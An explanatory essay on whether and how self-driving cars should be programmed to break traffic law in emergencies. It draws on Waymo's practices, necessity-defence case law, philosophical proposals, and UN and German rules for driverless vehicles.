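# Programming self-driving cars for emergencies in which breaking traffic law may be right

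## When would a self-driving car have reason to break traffic law?

A self-driving car has hardware and software that do all the driving, at least under set conditions, without a human watching the road. Engineers call this the automated driving system, and they normally build it to obey traffic law. Human drivers are under the same law, but most people accept that a driver may break it in a real emergency, and courts sometimes agree. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued since the early 2010s over whether a machine should ever do the same, and on whose judgement.

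Suppose a man is riding home alone in a robotaxi, a taxi with no driver, when he feels a crushing pain in his chest. The nearest hospital is six miles away, or twelve minutes at an average of 30 mph. If the car speeds and runs the red lights, it might average 45 mph and take eight. He presses the help button on the screen, and within a minute or so a staff member answers and calls 911. He can change the destination to the hospital, or have the car pull over and wait for an ambulance. If he chooses the hospital, the car keeps to the speed limit and waits at every red light, even with nobody else on the road.

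Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has roughly those arrangements. Its passenger safety plan is in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's public utilities regulator. The plan's passage on medical events describes staff watching for trouble, helping the rider and calling 911, but doesn't mention driving faster.

The same question arises in three other situations. In the swerve case, the car can avoid an imminent collision only by an illegal manoeuvre lasting seconds, such as crossing a double yellow line. In the ambulance case, an emergency vehicle can pass only if the car runs a red light, crosses a line or mounts the kerb. In the escape case, the occupants can get away from a threatening person or vehicle only if the car drives illegally.

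### How the car drives, and what it does when it cannot

A car's options in these situations depend on how it works. Waymo's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a set of sensors (cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light) and software that works out where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do. The planner handles the last step. It chooses a trajectory, which is the car's path for the next few seconds and its speed at each point. The control software turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration, and the cycle repeats with fresh sensor data. The planner would normally make any decision to break a rule, but a good decision depends on the earlier steps being right. If the sensors miss a man lying in the road, the planner won't swerve to avoid him, even if it is allowed to.

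Every system also has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. Waymo's covers freeways, city streets and rural roads at every speed limit and at all hours, including in rain and fog, but excludes roads with widespread snow or ice. The domain does little to separate emergencies from ordinary trips, since a heart attack can happen on a dry street that the car has mapped in detail.

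When the system cannot or should not continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a safe stop. Waymo tells riders that the car will pull over or, if that is safest, stop in the road. On a freeway, the cars aim to leave at an exit and find a safe spot nearby, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). This approach assumes that a stopped car is safe, which is right for most faults but fits the four emergencies badly. An attacker may want the car to stop, and a stopped car may block an ambulance. Under Waymo's safety plan, a car that detects that someone has manipulated its outside sensors stops, or stays stopped, until it is safe to proceed. That is a sensible response to a vandal but could be the wrong one if someone is trying to drag a passenger out of the car.

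The last piece is remote assistance, in which staff at a distance advise the car or speak to its passengers without steering it moment by moment. A Waymo car can request context about a confusing scene, and the system is designed to provide help within seconds. In very limited circumstances, such as getting a stranded car off a freeway lane and onto the shoulder, staff can move the car at very low speed over a very short distance. They therefore cannot drive the man with chest pain to hospital above the speed limit; the car's own planner would have to do that.

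### Comparing the four cases

| | Swerve | Ambulance | Hospital | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the violation lasts | Seconds | Seconds, perhaps a minute | Minutes, perhaps the whole trip | Seconds to get clear, minutes in a pursuit |
| Who is in danger | The occupants, or a person in the car's path | A patient or victim somewhere else | The passenger | The occupants |
| Who bears the added risk | People in the next lane or on the verge | Cross traffic, people on the pavement, the occupants | Everyone along the route, and the passenger | Bystanders, the attacker, other traffic |
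| Can the sensors see the emergency? | Usually | Usually, from siren and lights | Barely | They see people and vehicles, but not intentions |
| Is there a lawful alternative? | None in time | Often, at the price of delay | Yes: an ambulance, or a lawful drive | Sometimes: locked doors, a call to the police, a clear road |

The swerve and hospital cases differ most. When a car has to swerve, its sensors can pick up everything that matters, but there is no time to consult anyone. On the way to hospital there is time, but what matters is happening inside the passenger's body. Robotaxis do have cabin cameras, and Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs* list helping in an emergency among their uses, adding that the car records no sound unless the rider is speaking with support staff. But video of a man clutching his chest doesn't show whether he is having a heart attack, has indigestion, or is pretending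 to be ill because he is late for a flight.

The hospital case also puts the most people at risk. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) compares three cars that brake equally hard for the same object after the same 0.7-second reaction time. The car travelling at 30 mph stops in 86 feet, just short of the object. The one at 35 mph hits it at 20.8 mph, and the one at 59 mph hits it at 56.6 mph. A pedestrian who steps out along those six miles faces that extra danger and gets nothing from it. A swerve can endanger a stranger too, but only someone beside the car at that moment, and the car may be able to detect that nobody is there.

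When a self-driving car breaks traffic law to let an ambulance through, the person who benefits is almost certainly not in the car, so there is little reason to suspect the company of protecting its customers at other people's expense. Ambulances are also comparatively easy to detect. According to Waymo's *First Responders* page, the car's sensors recognise emergency vehicles by their appearance, sirens and lights, and the car yields whichever way they are heading. If one approaches from behind with its lights flashing, the car pulls over once it finds a safe place. This is harder when the car has no lawful place to go, for instance when it is first in the queue at a red light with a kerb on one side and traffic on the other.

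In the escape case, the sensors provide only part of the information the car needs. Waymo's cars can detect a crowd in the roadway, make a multi-point turn to get away from an emergency scene, honk, and play a warning that the authorities are coming. But it is much harder to tell from the positions of the people around the car whether they are celebrating, protesting or about to smash a window. If the car forced its way out, it would hit these same people.

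### Everyday rule-bending and the trolley problem

In *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Lin described a small branch poking out into a road with no oncoming traffic. A human driver would drift over the double yellow line to go round it, but an automated car that may never cross the line might come to a full stop and be hit by the driver behind. Lin asked whether such cars should never break the law, and pointed out that good judgement sometimes requires it, as when a driver speeds in an emergency. He also noted that a car that followed every regulation might, absurdly, not set off in daylight because of a broken headlight. A car under attack could speed away, call the police, stay to preserve evidence or perhaps defend itself, and Lin left open which it should do.

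The BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* cited an August 2014 Reuters interview with Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer. He said Google had programmed its cars to exceed the limit by up to 10 mph when surrounding traffic was speeding, because going slower could be dangerous. Britain's Department for Transport replied that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars.

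The branch and the speeding traffic are cases of everyday rule-bending, not emergencies. So is edging over a solid line to pass a double-parked van, which is mostly a problem of how to code the rule. Drivers bend rules like these constantly. When Waymo used its own cars to measure other drivers' speeds in Phoenix and San Francisco over ten days in 2023, it found them speeding between 27 and 47 per cent of the time, depending on the road. Drivers usually do this for a smoother trip or to save a little time, and if the bending is harmless, a legislature can simply change the rule. In an emergency, the rule is a good one and should stay, but obeying it in that instance may let somebody come to serious harm. The legal defence of necessity applies only to emergencies, and excuses a violation that was the only reasonable way to avoid a greater and imminent harm.

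The line between everyday driving and emergencies is not always sharp. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law*, a law review post, describes a car joining a crowded highway where the only safe gap requires going 1 mph over the limit. If the car is forbidden to speed, it may have to brake hard when nobody behind it expects that. An ordinary merge can then become an emergency in which a car has to swerve, all within a second or two. The same post reports that the Law Commission, the British law reform body, asked for views on three ways automated vehicles might break the rules: mounting the kerb, exceeding the speed limit, and edging through pedestrians. Each can arise in everyday driving or in an emergency.

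Discussions of self-driving cars also often turn to the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, devised by the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Someone dies either way, and the question is who. In the four emergencies, the conflict is between obeying a rule and preventing a harm, and often some option hurts nobody, such as swerving into an empty lane or moving into a clear junction to make room for an ambulance. The question is whether the car may take that option although it is illegal. A swerve does become a trolley problem if there is a cyclist in the next lane, and speeding to hospital is a weaker version of one, since it probably helps one person but exposes many others to small risks. But solving the trolley problem would still leave most of the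 programming problem unsolved, because it assumes that the outcomes are known, and on the road they are always uncertain.

### Goodall's threshold for crossing the line

In *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?* (2016), Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, imagines a crash in 2034. A drunken man falls off the pavement in front of a driverless car, which has no time to brake, stays in its lane and kills him. It could have crossed the double yellow line and hit an empty driverless vehicle in the next lane. The man's family sues, and their lawyer asks the lead software designer why the car did not swerve.

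Lin argues that people forgive a driver's bad split-second reaction, but that a programmer's choice is premeditated. The designer of a self-driving car has had years to think about emergencies, which also weakens the most natural defence a company could offer, that its car complied with the law. As Goodall notes, traffic law relies on drivers' common sense and gives very little guidance on the moments before a crash. Virginia law does allow for such emergencies, but only if the driver can make the movement "safely", so the developer still has to decide what counts as safe.

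A car can rarely detect with certainty that the other lane is clear. Its confidence might be 98 per cent, which means being wrong once in 50 crossings, or 99.99 per cent, which means being wrong once in 10,000. Goodall argues that engineers have to decide in advance how much confidence is enough, and that the threshold should depend on what the car is avoiding, such as a plastic bag or a fallen pedestrian.

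He gives no formula, but one follows from his definition of risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its likelihood. Let p be the car's confidence that the other lane is clear, H the harm if it is not, and h the expected harm of staying in lane. The expected harm of crossing is (1 − p) × H, so crossing is the smaller risk when p is greater than 1 − h/H. If the obstacle is a plastic bag, h is nearly zero, and the car should cross only when it is almost certain the other lane is clear. If the car will surely kill a pedestrian by staying in lane, and two people are at risk in the other lane, h is half of H, and the car should cross when it is more than 50 per cent confident that the other lane is clear.

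Many people will find that last result reckless, perhaps because they think it worse to endanger people in the other lane than to fail to save somebody who fell into the car's own lane. The formula gives that difference no weight. A practical objection is that the formula needs plausible probabilities for each of the many kinds of crash. Goodall expects these to take a long time to obtain, because a typical American driver crashes only about once every 160,000 miles. Designers still have to choose a threshold, since even a car that never crosses the line has one, set at 100 per cent.

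### What robotaxi operators say about speed limits

Google's project became Waymo, and the 2014 policy did not last. By 2023, Waymo said it designed its system to follow speed limits. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* describes a little more flexibility, with Waymo's cars keeping to the posted limit but going slower in construction areas and slightly faster to change lanes, for example.

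Tesla's robotaxis behave more like Google's early cars. Sherwood News found several videos of them driving five or more miles per hour over the limit. Tesla enthusiasts defend this as matching the flow of traffic, much as Dolgov once did. Tesla did not answer the outlet's questions about its policy. In its consumer cars, which a human must supervise, the owner can set how far over the limit the system may go. Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that the comparison with human speeders fails because a computer faces neither tickets nor jail. In *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit*, Moran (2025) writes from a pedestrian's perspective and finds that a car that keeps to the limit makes people less anxious.

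These statements are about ordinary traffic. The nearest thing to an emergency policy came in November 2025, when Waymo opened freeway rides to the public. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported that the cars would generally drive no faster than the posted maximum, often 65 mph, but that a spokesperson said they might exceed it by a few miles per hour for safety in extraordinary circumstances. That would allow a car to speed up briefly to avoid a crash. It would do little for the man with chest pain, because driving six miles at 68 mph instead of 65 saves about fifteen seconds.

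For now the freeway policy is largely on hold. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Three of its cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, though Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. A car that misreads a line of patrol vehicles may also misread a situation that is supposed to justify breaking traffic law.

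## When does the law excuse a human driver?

A human driver who breaks a traffic rule in an emergency may escape conviction in two ways. The rule may contain an exception that covers what he did, so he has committed no offence. Otherwise he needs a general defence, which American courts usually call necessity and English courts call duress of circumstances. A programmer can copy an exception into software more or less as the legislature wrote it, but the general defence is much harder because a jury applies it after the event, to one driver and what he believed at the time.

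### Exceptions within the rule

In the swerve case, a driver often needs no defence. Texas law requires drivers to stay in a single lane "as nearly as practical" and to leave it only when it is safe. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), judges of the state's highest criminal court wrote that a driver commits no offence by deviating somewhat to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of the bike lane. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) treats this as express permission that developers can rely on, and it covers a case very like Lin's branch.

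But only four judges took that view of the statute. On their reading, a driver who left the lane without good reason committed an offence even if nobody was in danger. In *The State of Texas v. Sheila Jo Hardin* (2022), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals rejected that reading by six votes to three, holding that a driver breaks the rule only by leaving the lane unsafely. A police officer in Corpus Christi had stopped a truck because a rear tyre rode over the lane line for a few seconds, with no other vehicle nearby.

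Whether a Texas driver may swerve therefore depends mostly on whether the next lane is clear, which is what Goodall's threshold is for. But the line in *Hardin* separated two lanes going the same way, so the case doesn't settle when a driver may cross a double yellow line. Abbott complains in *DWI Corner, FTMSL*, a column for Texas prosecutors, that the lane offence is in "the most difficult statute to interpret". An engineer who had programmed a car to follow the 2016 reading would have had to rewrite the code in 2022.

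England has an exception for a much wider range of emergencies, but it covers only driving off the road. Section 34 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 prohibits this, for instance on moorland or a bridleway. Under section 34(4), the driver escapes conviction if he proves that he did it to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency. That could protect someone who drives across a field to get away from a man with a gun. It doesn't help a driver who speeds or runs a red light.

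Courts sometimes also read an exception into a rule that doesn't state one. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (New York, 1939), a woman and her brother were walking along a highway with traffic behind them, although a statute required pedestrians to walk facing traffic. Traffic was heavy on the required side and very light on the side they chose. Ellman's car hit them and killed the brother. New York's highest court held that breaking the statute was not negligence in itself, because the legislature could not have meant people to follow a safety rule when doing so was more dangerous than breaking it.

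The reasoning in *Tedla* fits a car that has to cross a line or briefly speed up to avoid a crash, because lane rules and speed limits exist to prevent crashes. It helps little in the hospital case, because the speed limit still protects pedestrians along the route, however ill the passenger is.

### Florida's six conditions for necessity

If no exception applies, the driver has to fall back on necessity. The *Florida Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases* set out the defence more clearly than most court opinions. A Florida jury has to find that:

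1. the driver reasonably believed there was a danger or emergency, which he had not intentionally caused;
2. it threatened significant harm to him or to somebody else;
3. the harm was real, imminent and impending;
4. he had no reasonable way of avoiding it except by committing the offence;
5. he committed the offence in order to avoid it;
6. the harm he avoided outweighs the harm he caused.

If the jurors have a reasonable doubt about whether he acted out of necessity, they should acquit.

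The driver can be mistaken about the danger, despite the word "real". The defence requires that he believed in the danger and that a reasonably cautious person in his position would have believed that breaking the law was the only way to avoid it. A man who speeds to hospital because his wife has crushing chest pain does not lose the defence merely because she turns out to have indigestion. A driver's belief is easier to defend in the swerve and ambulance cases than in the escape case, where he has to guess what strangers intend.

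A driver who intentionally causes the emergency loses the defence of necessity. A robotaxi passenger who fakes a heart attack is not the driver, so this condition would not obviously stop the company from claiming necessity if it reasonably believed the emergency was real. The car may also create an emergency by mistake, perhaps by pulling out too early. D'Amato and colleagues accept that the defence may then fail in court, but argue that the car should still break traffic law if that prevents an injury.

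The defence also covers a threat of significant harm to "somebody else", which matters most when an ambulance needs to pass, since the patient is a stranger to the driver. The harm must be about to happen, as it plainly is when a collision is two seconds away. A heart attack probably qualifies, but a broken wrist doesn't, although both need a hospital. The defence ends when the danger does, so a driver escaping attackers has to slow down and stop at red lights again once he has left them half a mile behind, unless they are following him.

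Having no reasonable alternative is the hardest requirement to meet. In the swerve case, the alternative is usually braking, so the driver can claim necessity only if braking would not have been enough. An ambulance stuck behind a car at a red light may get through ten seconds later without anyone breaking the law, and whether that delay is reasonable depends on the patient's condition. In the other two cases, locking the doors or waiting for an ambulance may be enough.

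The driver must also have broken the rule to avoid the harm, so someone who was speeding anyway cannot rely on an emergency he learned about later. D'Amato and colleagues think weighing the harms is trivial when a car avoids a collision and causes no harm beyond crossing a line or exceeding a limit. They add that if the car swerves into a space its sensors can't see, a court may call that negligent rather than necessary. Speeding to hospital is harder to weigh because it puts many other people at some risk.

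### Speeding for someone who is ill

The best-known American remark about such trips comes from *People v. Morris* (1987), a case that the driver lost in the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of California. In May 1985, a police officer in Ventura saw Ronald Morris ride his motorcycle through a red light one evening. The opinion's footnotes describe what followed. The officer chased Morris at about 70 mph, and Morris was still pulling away. He went through a stop sign and overtook traffic in the bicycle lane, where a car turning right had to jerk back out of his way. He stopped at a house, told the officer that he didn't know what had come over him, and in five or ten minutes never mentioned an emergency.

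At his trial, Morris said he had believed that his girlfriend was at home having a miscarriage. The jury considered the defence of necessity but convicted him of reckless driving. On appeal, the court assumed that his evidence was true but held that the jury should not have considered the defence, because the girlfriend was not on the motorcycle and Morris could have telephoned for help. Judge Yegan wrote that an ambulance would have warned other people with its lights and siren, and that ruling otherwise would issue an unwarranted "reckless driver's license".

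In the same opinion, Yegan wrote the often-quoted line that no citizen can reasonably be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". He was referring to a driver who is ill, or presumably has an ill passenger, and he thought such a driver should be allowed to put the defence to a jury. Morris was in neither position, so the remark had no bearing on the outcome of his case. D'Amato and colleagues quote it as though Morris had been on the way to a hospital, which makes the case sound much more favourable to speeding than it was.

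The opinion supports arguments both for and against a defence in the case of the man with chest pain in section 1. He is a passenger, so he is the kind of person the court in Yegan had in mind. But the staff member has already phoned for help, and a speeding robotaxi has no siren. The defence would probably depend on how long the ambulance would take. If it would reach him in five minutes, with equipment and a crew, an eight-minute dash would be hard to justify. If it is half an hour away, a jury might well find waiting unreasonable.

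The law in continental Europe may be more generous. D'Amato and colleagues cite a 2017 article by Henry Prakken, who noted that Dutch case law accepts running a red light to get an injured person to hospital. In Germany, section 34 of the Criminal Code makes an otherwise criminal act lawful if it is the only way to avert an imminent danger, is an appropriate means of doing so, and protects an interest that "substantially outweighs" the one it harms. Coca-Vila (2017), in *Self-driving Cars in Dilemmatic Situations*, argues that a driver taking a critically ill person to hospital can be justified in exceeding the speed limit, provided he doesn't specifically endanger anyone's life. On that view, he may speed along an empty road but not force his way through a crowded crossing.

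### Fleeing an attacker

The earliest leading English cases on dangerous driving in an emergency involved drivers who thought they were about to be attacked. In *R v Willer* (1986), a gang of youths surrounded and threatened a driver, who escaped by driving slowly over the pavement and into a shopping precinct. The trial judge ruled that Willer could not rely on the defence of necessity, and he pleaded guilty to reckless driving. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the jury should have been allowed to decide whether he had acted under duress.

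In *R v Conway* (1988), two men approached a car whose passenger had recently escaped a shooting. The passenger shouted at Conway to drive off, and he did so recklessly. The men were plain-clothes police officers. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction too, because the jury had heard nothing about duress of circumstances. It limited the defence to drivers who, viewed objectively, were acting to avoid a threat of death or serious injury. That test is stricter than Florida's "significant harm", and somebody thumping on the roof of a robotaxi would probably not count as such a threat.

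*Conway* also shows how easily a driver fleeing an apparent attack can be mistaken about the threat. A jury may forgive one frightened driver for fleeing from the police. But a company that programs its cars to flee whenever two men run towards them can expect some of those men to be police officers and others to be running for unrelated reasons.

### Justification and excuse

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of defence. A justification means the act was not wrong in the circumstances, as when someone uses force in self-defence. An excuse means the act was wrong but the person is not to blame. The standard example is a bank clerk who hands over the bank's money at gunpoint. Either way the defendant goes free, but other people may lawfully help with a justified act, whereas an excuse protects only the person under pressure.

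This matters for self-driving cars because, as Lin notes, a programmer's choice is premeditated. If necessity excuses drivers only because panic overcame their will, a programmer cannot rely on it. Coca-Vila concludes that the law must specify which manoeuvres are right rather than leave courts to excuse them case by case.

Santoni de Sio (2017), in *Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity*, replies that necessity is a justification as well as an excuse. His main evidence is a 2001 English case about conjoined twins. Doctors expected both girls to die within six months if they stayed joined. If surgeons separated them, the stronger twin had a 94 per cent chance of survival and the weaker was certain to die. The Court of Appeal authorised the operation, and one judge relied explicitly on necessity. Nobody was acting in a panic, and the judges heard expert evidence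 and decided before the operation, so necessity can at least sometimes cover a planned harm.

The case is a narrow precedent, as Santoni de Sio acknowledges. The weaker twin would have died soon anyway, her condition threatened her sister, and a court had given permission. None of this is true of a pedestrian on the pavement. Still, most illegal manoeuvres in the four emergencies would kill nobody if they went well. If the law can justify a planned death, it would be odd if it could never justify planning to cross into another lane illegally.

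### From one driver to a fleet

Even if necessity can justify programmed behaviour, its conditions are hard to apply to it. The Florida test depends on what the defendant believed, and a car probably doesn't believe anything in the relevant sense. Santoni de Sio replies that a person, such as the programmer, manufacturer or owner, must answer for what the car does and can raise the defence. But Florida jurors must judge a defendant by the circumstances around him when the offence was committed. The programmer wrote the rule at a desk, perhaps three years earlier, and faced no imminent danger. A court would have to ask instead whether it was reasonable to write a rule for danger of that kind.

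When a driver reasonably but wrongly thinks the next lane is clear, the jury considers that one mistake. Suppose a company lets its cars cross the line when their software estimates a 98 per cent chance that the next lane is clear, and that this happens 1,000 times a year across the fleet. If the estimate is accurate, the company knows in advance that about 20 of those cars will move into an occupied lane, though not which ones. I think this knowledge makes the company's choice easier to examine but not necessarily worse, since a thousand human drivers who judged the lane equally well would make about as many mistakes, even though nobody had estimated the number beforehand.

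A rule for a fleet is also a standing permission of the kind that worried the *Morris* court. A court can excuse one driver without changing the speed limit. But if a manufacturer programs its cars to speed whenever a passenger reports chest pain, passengers will learn that reporting chest pain makes the car go faster. Santoni de Sio, drawing on the legal scholar Ian Dennis, raises the general problem that the harm of breaking a rule includes long-term effects, such as a bad example or a loss of respect for the law, which are hard to weigh against a life saved today.

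Programming a car in advance does have one moral advantage. Coca-Vila observes that the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be, or whether the situation will ever arise, and so can't favour anyone in particular. This makes a general rule easier to defend to the people it may harm.

### Two proposals for what the car may do

Santoni de Sio and Coca-Vila both look to the law of necessity for rules a programmer could follow, and both reject the simplest rule, that the car should always do the least total harm.

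Santoni de Sio is most permissive about property. He cites *Ruiz v. Forman* (1974), in which an American court cleared a lorry driver who had gone onto private land and damaged it to avoid an oncoming vehicle. He concludes that the law may allow, or even require, a manufacturer to program cars to damage property, including the car itself, to spare people. In Goodall's imagined crash, this would favour crossing the double yellow line and hitting the empty driverless vehicle, as long as the car's occupants were not in serious danger.

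He is much stricter about people. The car should not systematically hit people whom only its decision puts in danger, even to save a larger number. It should not aim at a pedestrian or cyclist when it could hit another vehicle, no matter how carelessly they have behaved. It also should not choose to hit the vehicle with the best crash protection, because that would penalise people for buying safe cars.

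Coca-Vila starts from two principles, autonomy and solidarity. Under autonomy, each person bears their own bad luck and can't pass it on to someone uninvolved. Solidarity is a limited exception that requires people to accept some interference when it protects someone else's substantially weightier interest. To compare interests, he looks at what is at stake (life, health or property), how badly it would be harmed and how likely that harm is. He refuses to add up lives, so five people do not outweigh one.

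In section 1, crossing the line was the smaller risk if p was greater than 1 − h/H. If "substantially" means that the harm avoided has to be k times the harm risked, the threshold becomes 1 − h/(kH). With k set at 10 purely for illustration, one pedestrian certain to die and two people at risk in the other lane, the required confidence rises from 50 to 95 per cent. If lives can't be added together, as Coca-Vila believes, it is 90 per cent. He calls a mathematical approach to these factors wishful thinking, but a programmer has to choose some number.

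His principles give fairly clear answers in the four emergencies. A car may swerve into an empty lane because that doesn't shift the danger onto anyone. It may make room for an ambulance if the junction is clear, since this is a small interference to protect a weighty interest. It may speed to hospital on the condition already mentioned. When it is escaping an attacker, the principle of autonomy allows it to put him at risk, since he is responsible for the danger, but not to run down a bystander.

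These answers are harder to accept when someone will die. In one of Coca-Vila's examples, about ten young adults run recklessly into the road, and the car can avoid them only by killing an elderly cyclist. He would have the car hit the young adults, because they caused the danger and, in his view, the number of people killed should not affect the choice. Santoni de Sio would also protect the cyclist, who would be in danger only if the car turned towards him. But many people would give some weight to the additional deaths, and a company that programmed its cars this way would have trouble explaining the decision to the families of those killed.

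Coca-Vila wants legislation, rather than the company, to settle how cars behave in such emergencies. Santoni de Sio wants a public authority, preferably an elected body, to decide when a car may deliberately hit another vehicle or a person, partly because private companies might abuse the power and partly because people disagree about the answer. The surgeons in the conjoined twins case had a court order before they operated. There is no time to get one when a car has two seconds to swerve, so any permission has to be in place before the car sets off.

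## What do the rules for automated vehicles say?

Two kinds of rule could allow a self-driving car to break traffic law in an emergency. Approval rules set out what a car must be able to do before it may carry passengers, and enforcement rules determine who gets the ticket when it runs a red light. A country can be stricter about one kind than the other. Hardly any rules of either kind mention emergencies in which a passenger is dying.

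### The UN texts of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes common vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that drive with nobody supervising (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of two closely matched texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, as in Europe and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

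The draft that American regulators published for comment requires the automated driving system to "comply with traffic rules in accordance with the application of relevant law" wherever it operates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade group, quotes this clause in its comments. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), which summarizes the last changes before the vote on the UN Regulation, mentions no change to the clause.

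The clause contains no exception for emergencies, but the words "application of relevant law" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, they only determine which country's speed limits the manufacturer must use. On a looser one, the relevant law includes defences such as necessity, so a car that did what a court would excuse in a human driver would still comply. The strict reading is much easier to test. China has presented the UN experts with a method of checking compliance that has 12 core driving tasks and 398 evaluation criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance*. The method holds cars to the same rules as human drivers, but a defence that depends on what was reasonable in the circumstances would be hard to write as a test criterion.

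Other parts of the draft support the looser reading. The system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver", and such a driver will cross a solid line to avoid a child. It must not cause collisions, and it must react appropriately to priority vehicles such as ambulances, a requirement Consumer Reports (2026) noted in its comments. The manufacturer must defend its design in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A manufacturer could presumably use the safety case to argue for a brief illegal swerve, though the approval authority would not have to accept the argument.

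None of this helps much in the hospital case, because the duty to drive like a careful person concerns the safety of the driving, and the passenger's heart attack is not a driving hazard. Unless national law makes an exception, the car must keep to the speed limit. In the ambulance case, two duties conflict, because a car at the front of a queue may be unable to both react to the siren and obey the red light. The traffic-rules clause doesn't settle which duty comes first, so the answer again depends on national law.

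UNECE's *Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026) offers explanations and examples to help interpret the rules in ordinary, critical and failure situations, but it adds no obligations. It could help an approval authority interpret the traffic-rules clause, but it couldn't require a car to run a red light to make way for an ambulance. The document is also unfinished. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum planned to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027.

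Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the regulations were expected to take effect in roughly a month. The global technical regulation does not bind any car directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety agency, each country starts its own process to adopt some or all of it, and must give notice if it decides that it can't.

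The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American industry group, still objects to the traffic-rules clause. It supports the clause as a design goal, but argues that traffic laws "often require the exercise of judgment and discretion" and so cannot serve as an objective federal standard. It also sees no workable way to regulate and codify a separate version of the software for each jurisdiction. A regulator could avoid that second problem by checking whether a car obeys local law, without codifying its software. The need for judgement is a more serious problem, especially in emergencies.

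The Alliance would prefer a standard of no unreasonable risk. Under that standard, a regulator would judge an illegal swerve by the danger it created, roughly as Goodall would. But manufacturers would make the first estimate of the danger their own cars created, which is why Consumer Reports wants independent assessment of safety cases.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany has the most detailed rules for what a car should do when it cannot obey traffic law. A 2021 act added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act and allowed driverless cars in approved areas. Each car needs a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres but doesn't steer it.

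Suppose a driverless car is behind a delivery van that has broken down in a narrow street with a solid centre line. Section 1e requires the car to follow the rules of the road by itself. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition, which the act defines as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. The car then proposes a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line to pass the van, and sends the supervisor enough data to judge the situation. Under section 1f, the supervisor must assess the proposal and release the car if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger anybody, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a safe stop.

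This is a sensible way to get past a van, because a minute's wait harms nobody. It also makes clear that only a human can grant an exception, even when the car detects that it needs one.

This rule doesn't help in the hospital case. It applies only when the car would have to break the law to continue its journey, and a car with a sick passenger can continue at 50 km/h, so it has no reason to stop and nothing to propose. Speeding in Germany is usually a regulatory offence rather than a crime, and section 16 of the Regulatory Offences Act allows a defence of necessity much like the one in the Criminal Code. A human driver taking the same man to hospital could plead necessity. But the act of 2021 gives the supervisor no power to lift the speed limit for a sick passenger, and a supervisor who found a way to do it would be relying on the general defence, which is uncertain.

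In the ambulance case, the result depends on which rule the programmer puts first. Section 38 of Germany's road traffic regulations requires everyone to clear the way immediately for a vehicle with blue lights and a siren. If that duty takes precedence over the red light, a car that edges over the stop line is complying with traffic law and needs no approval. If the red light comes first, the car can't lawfully move and must stand still in front of the ambulance with its hazard lights on.

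The supervisor could then approve a move over the line or onto the kerb, but might need 20 or 30 seconds to look at the pictures and decide. Restarting may also be slow. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which compares the EU, Swiss and German rules, reports that a car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. The technical standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. Applied literally, the requirement that the cause has gone would hold the car at the junction until the light turned green, when it would no longer need permission.

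The arrangement also depends on a connection. In October 2026, Britain presented a paper to the UN experts that separated remote assistance from remote driving. The German supervisor fits neither category neatly, because giving approval is more than providing information but less than steering. The paper also suggested possible new requirements for what a car does when expected help doesn't arrive, according to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A good test of these requirements would be a car that has no mobile signal when an ambulance is behind it.

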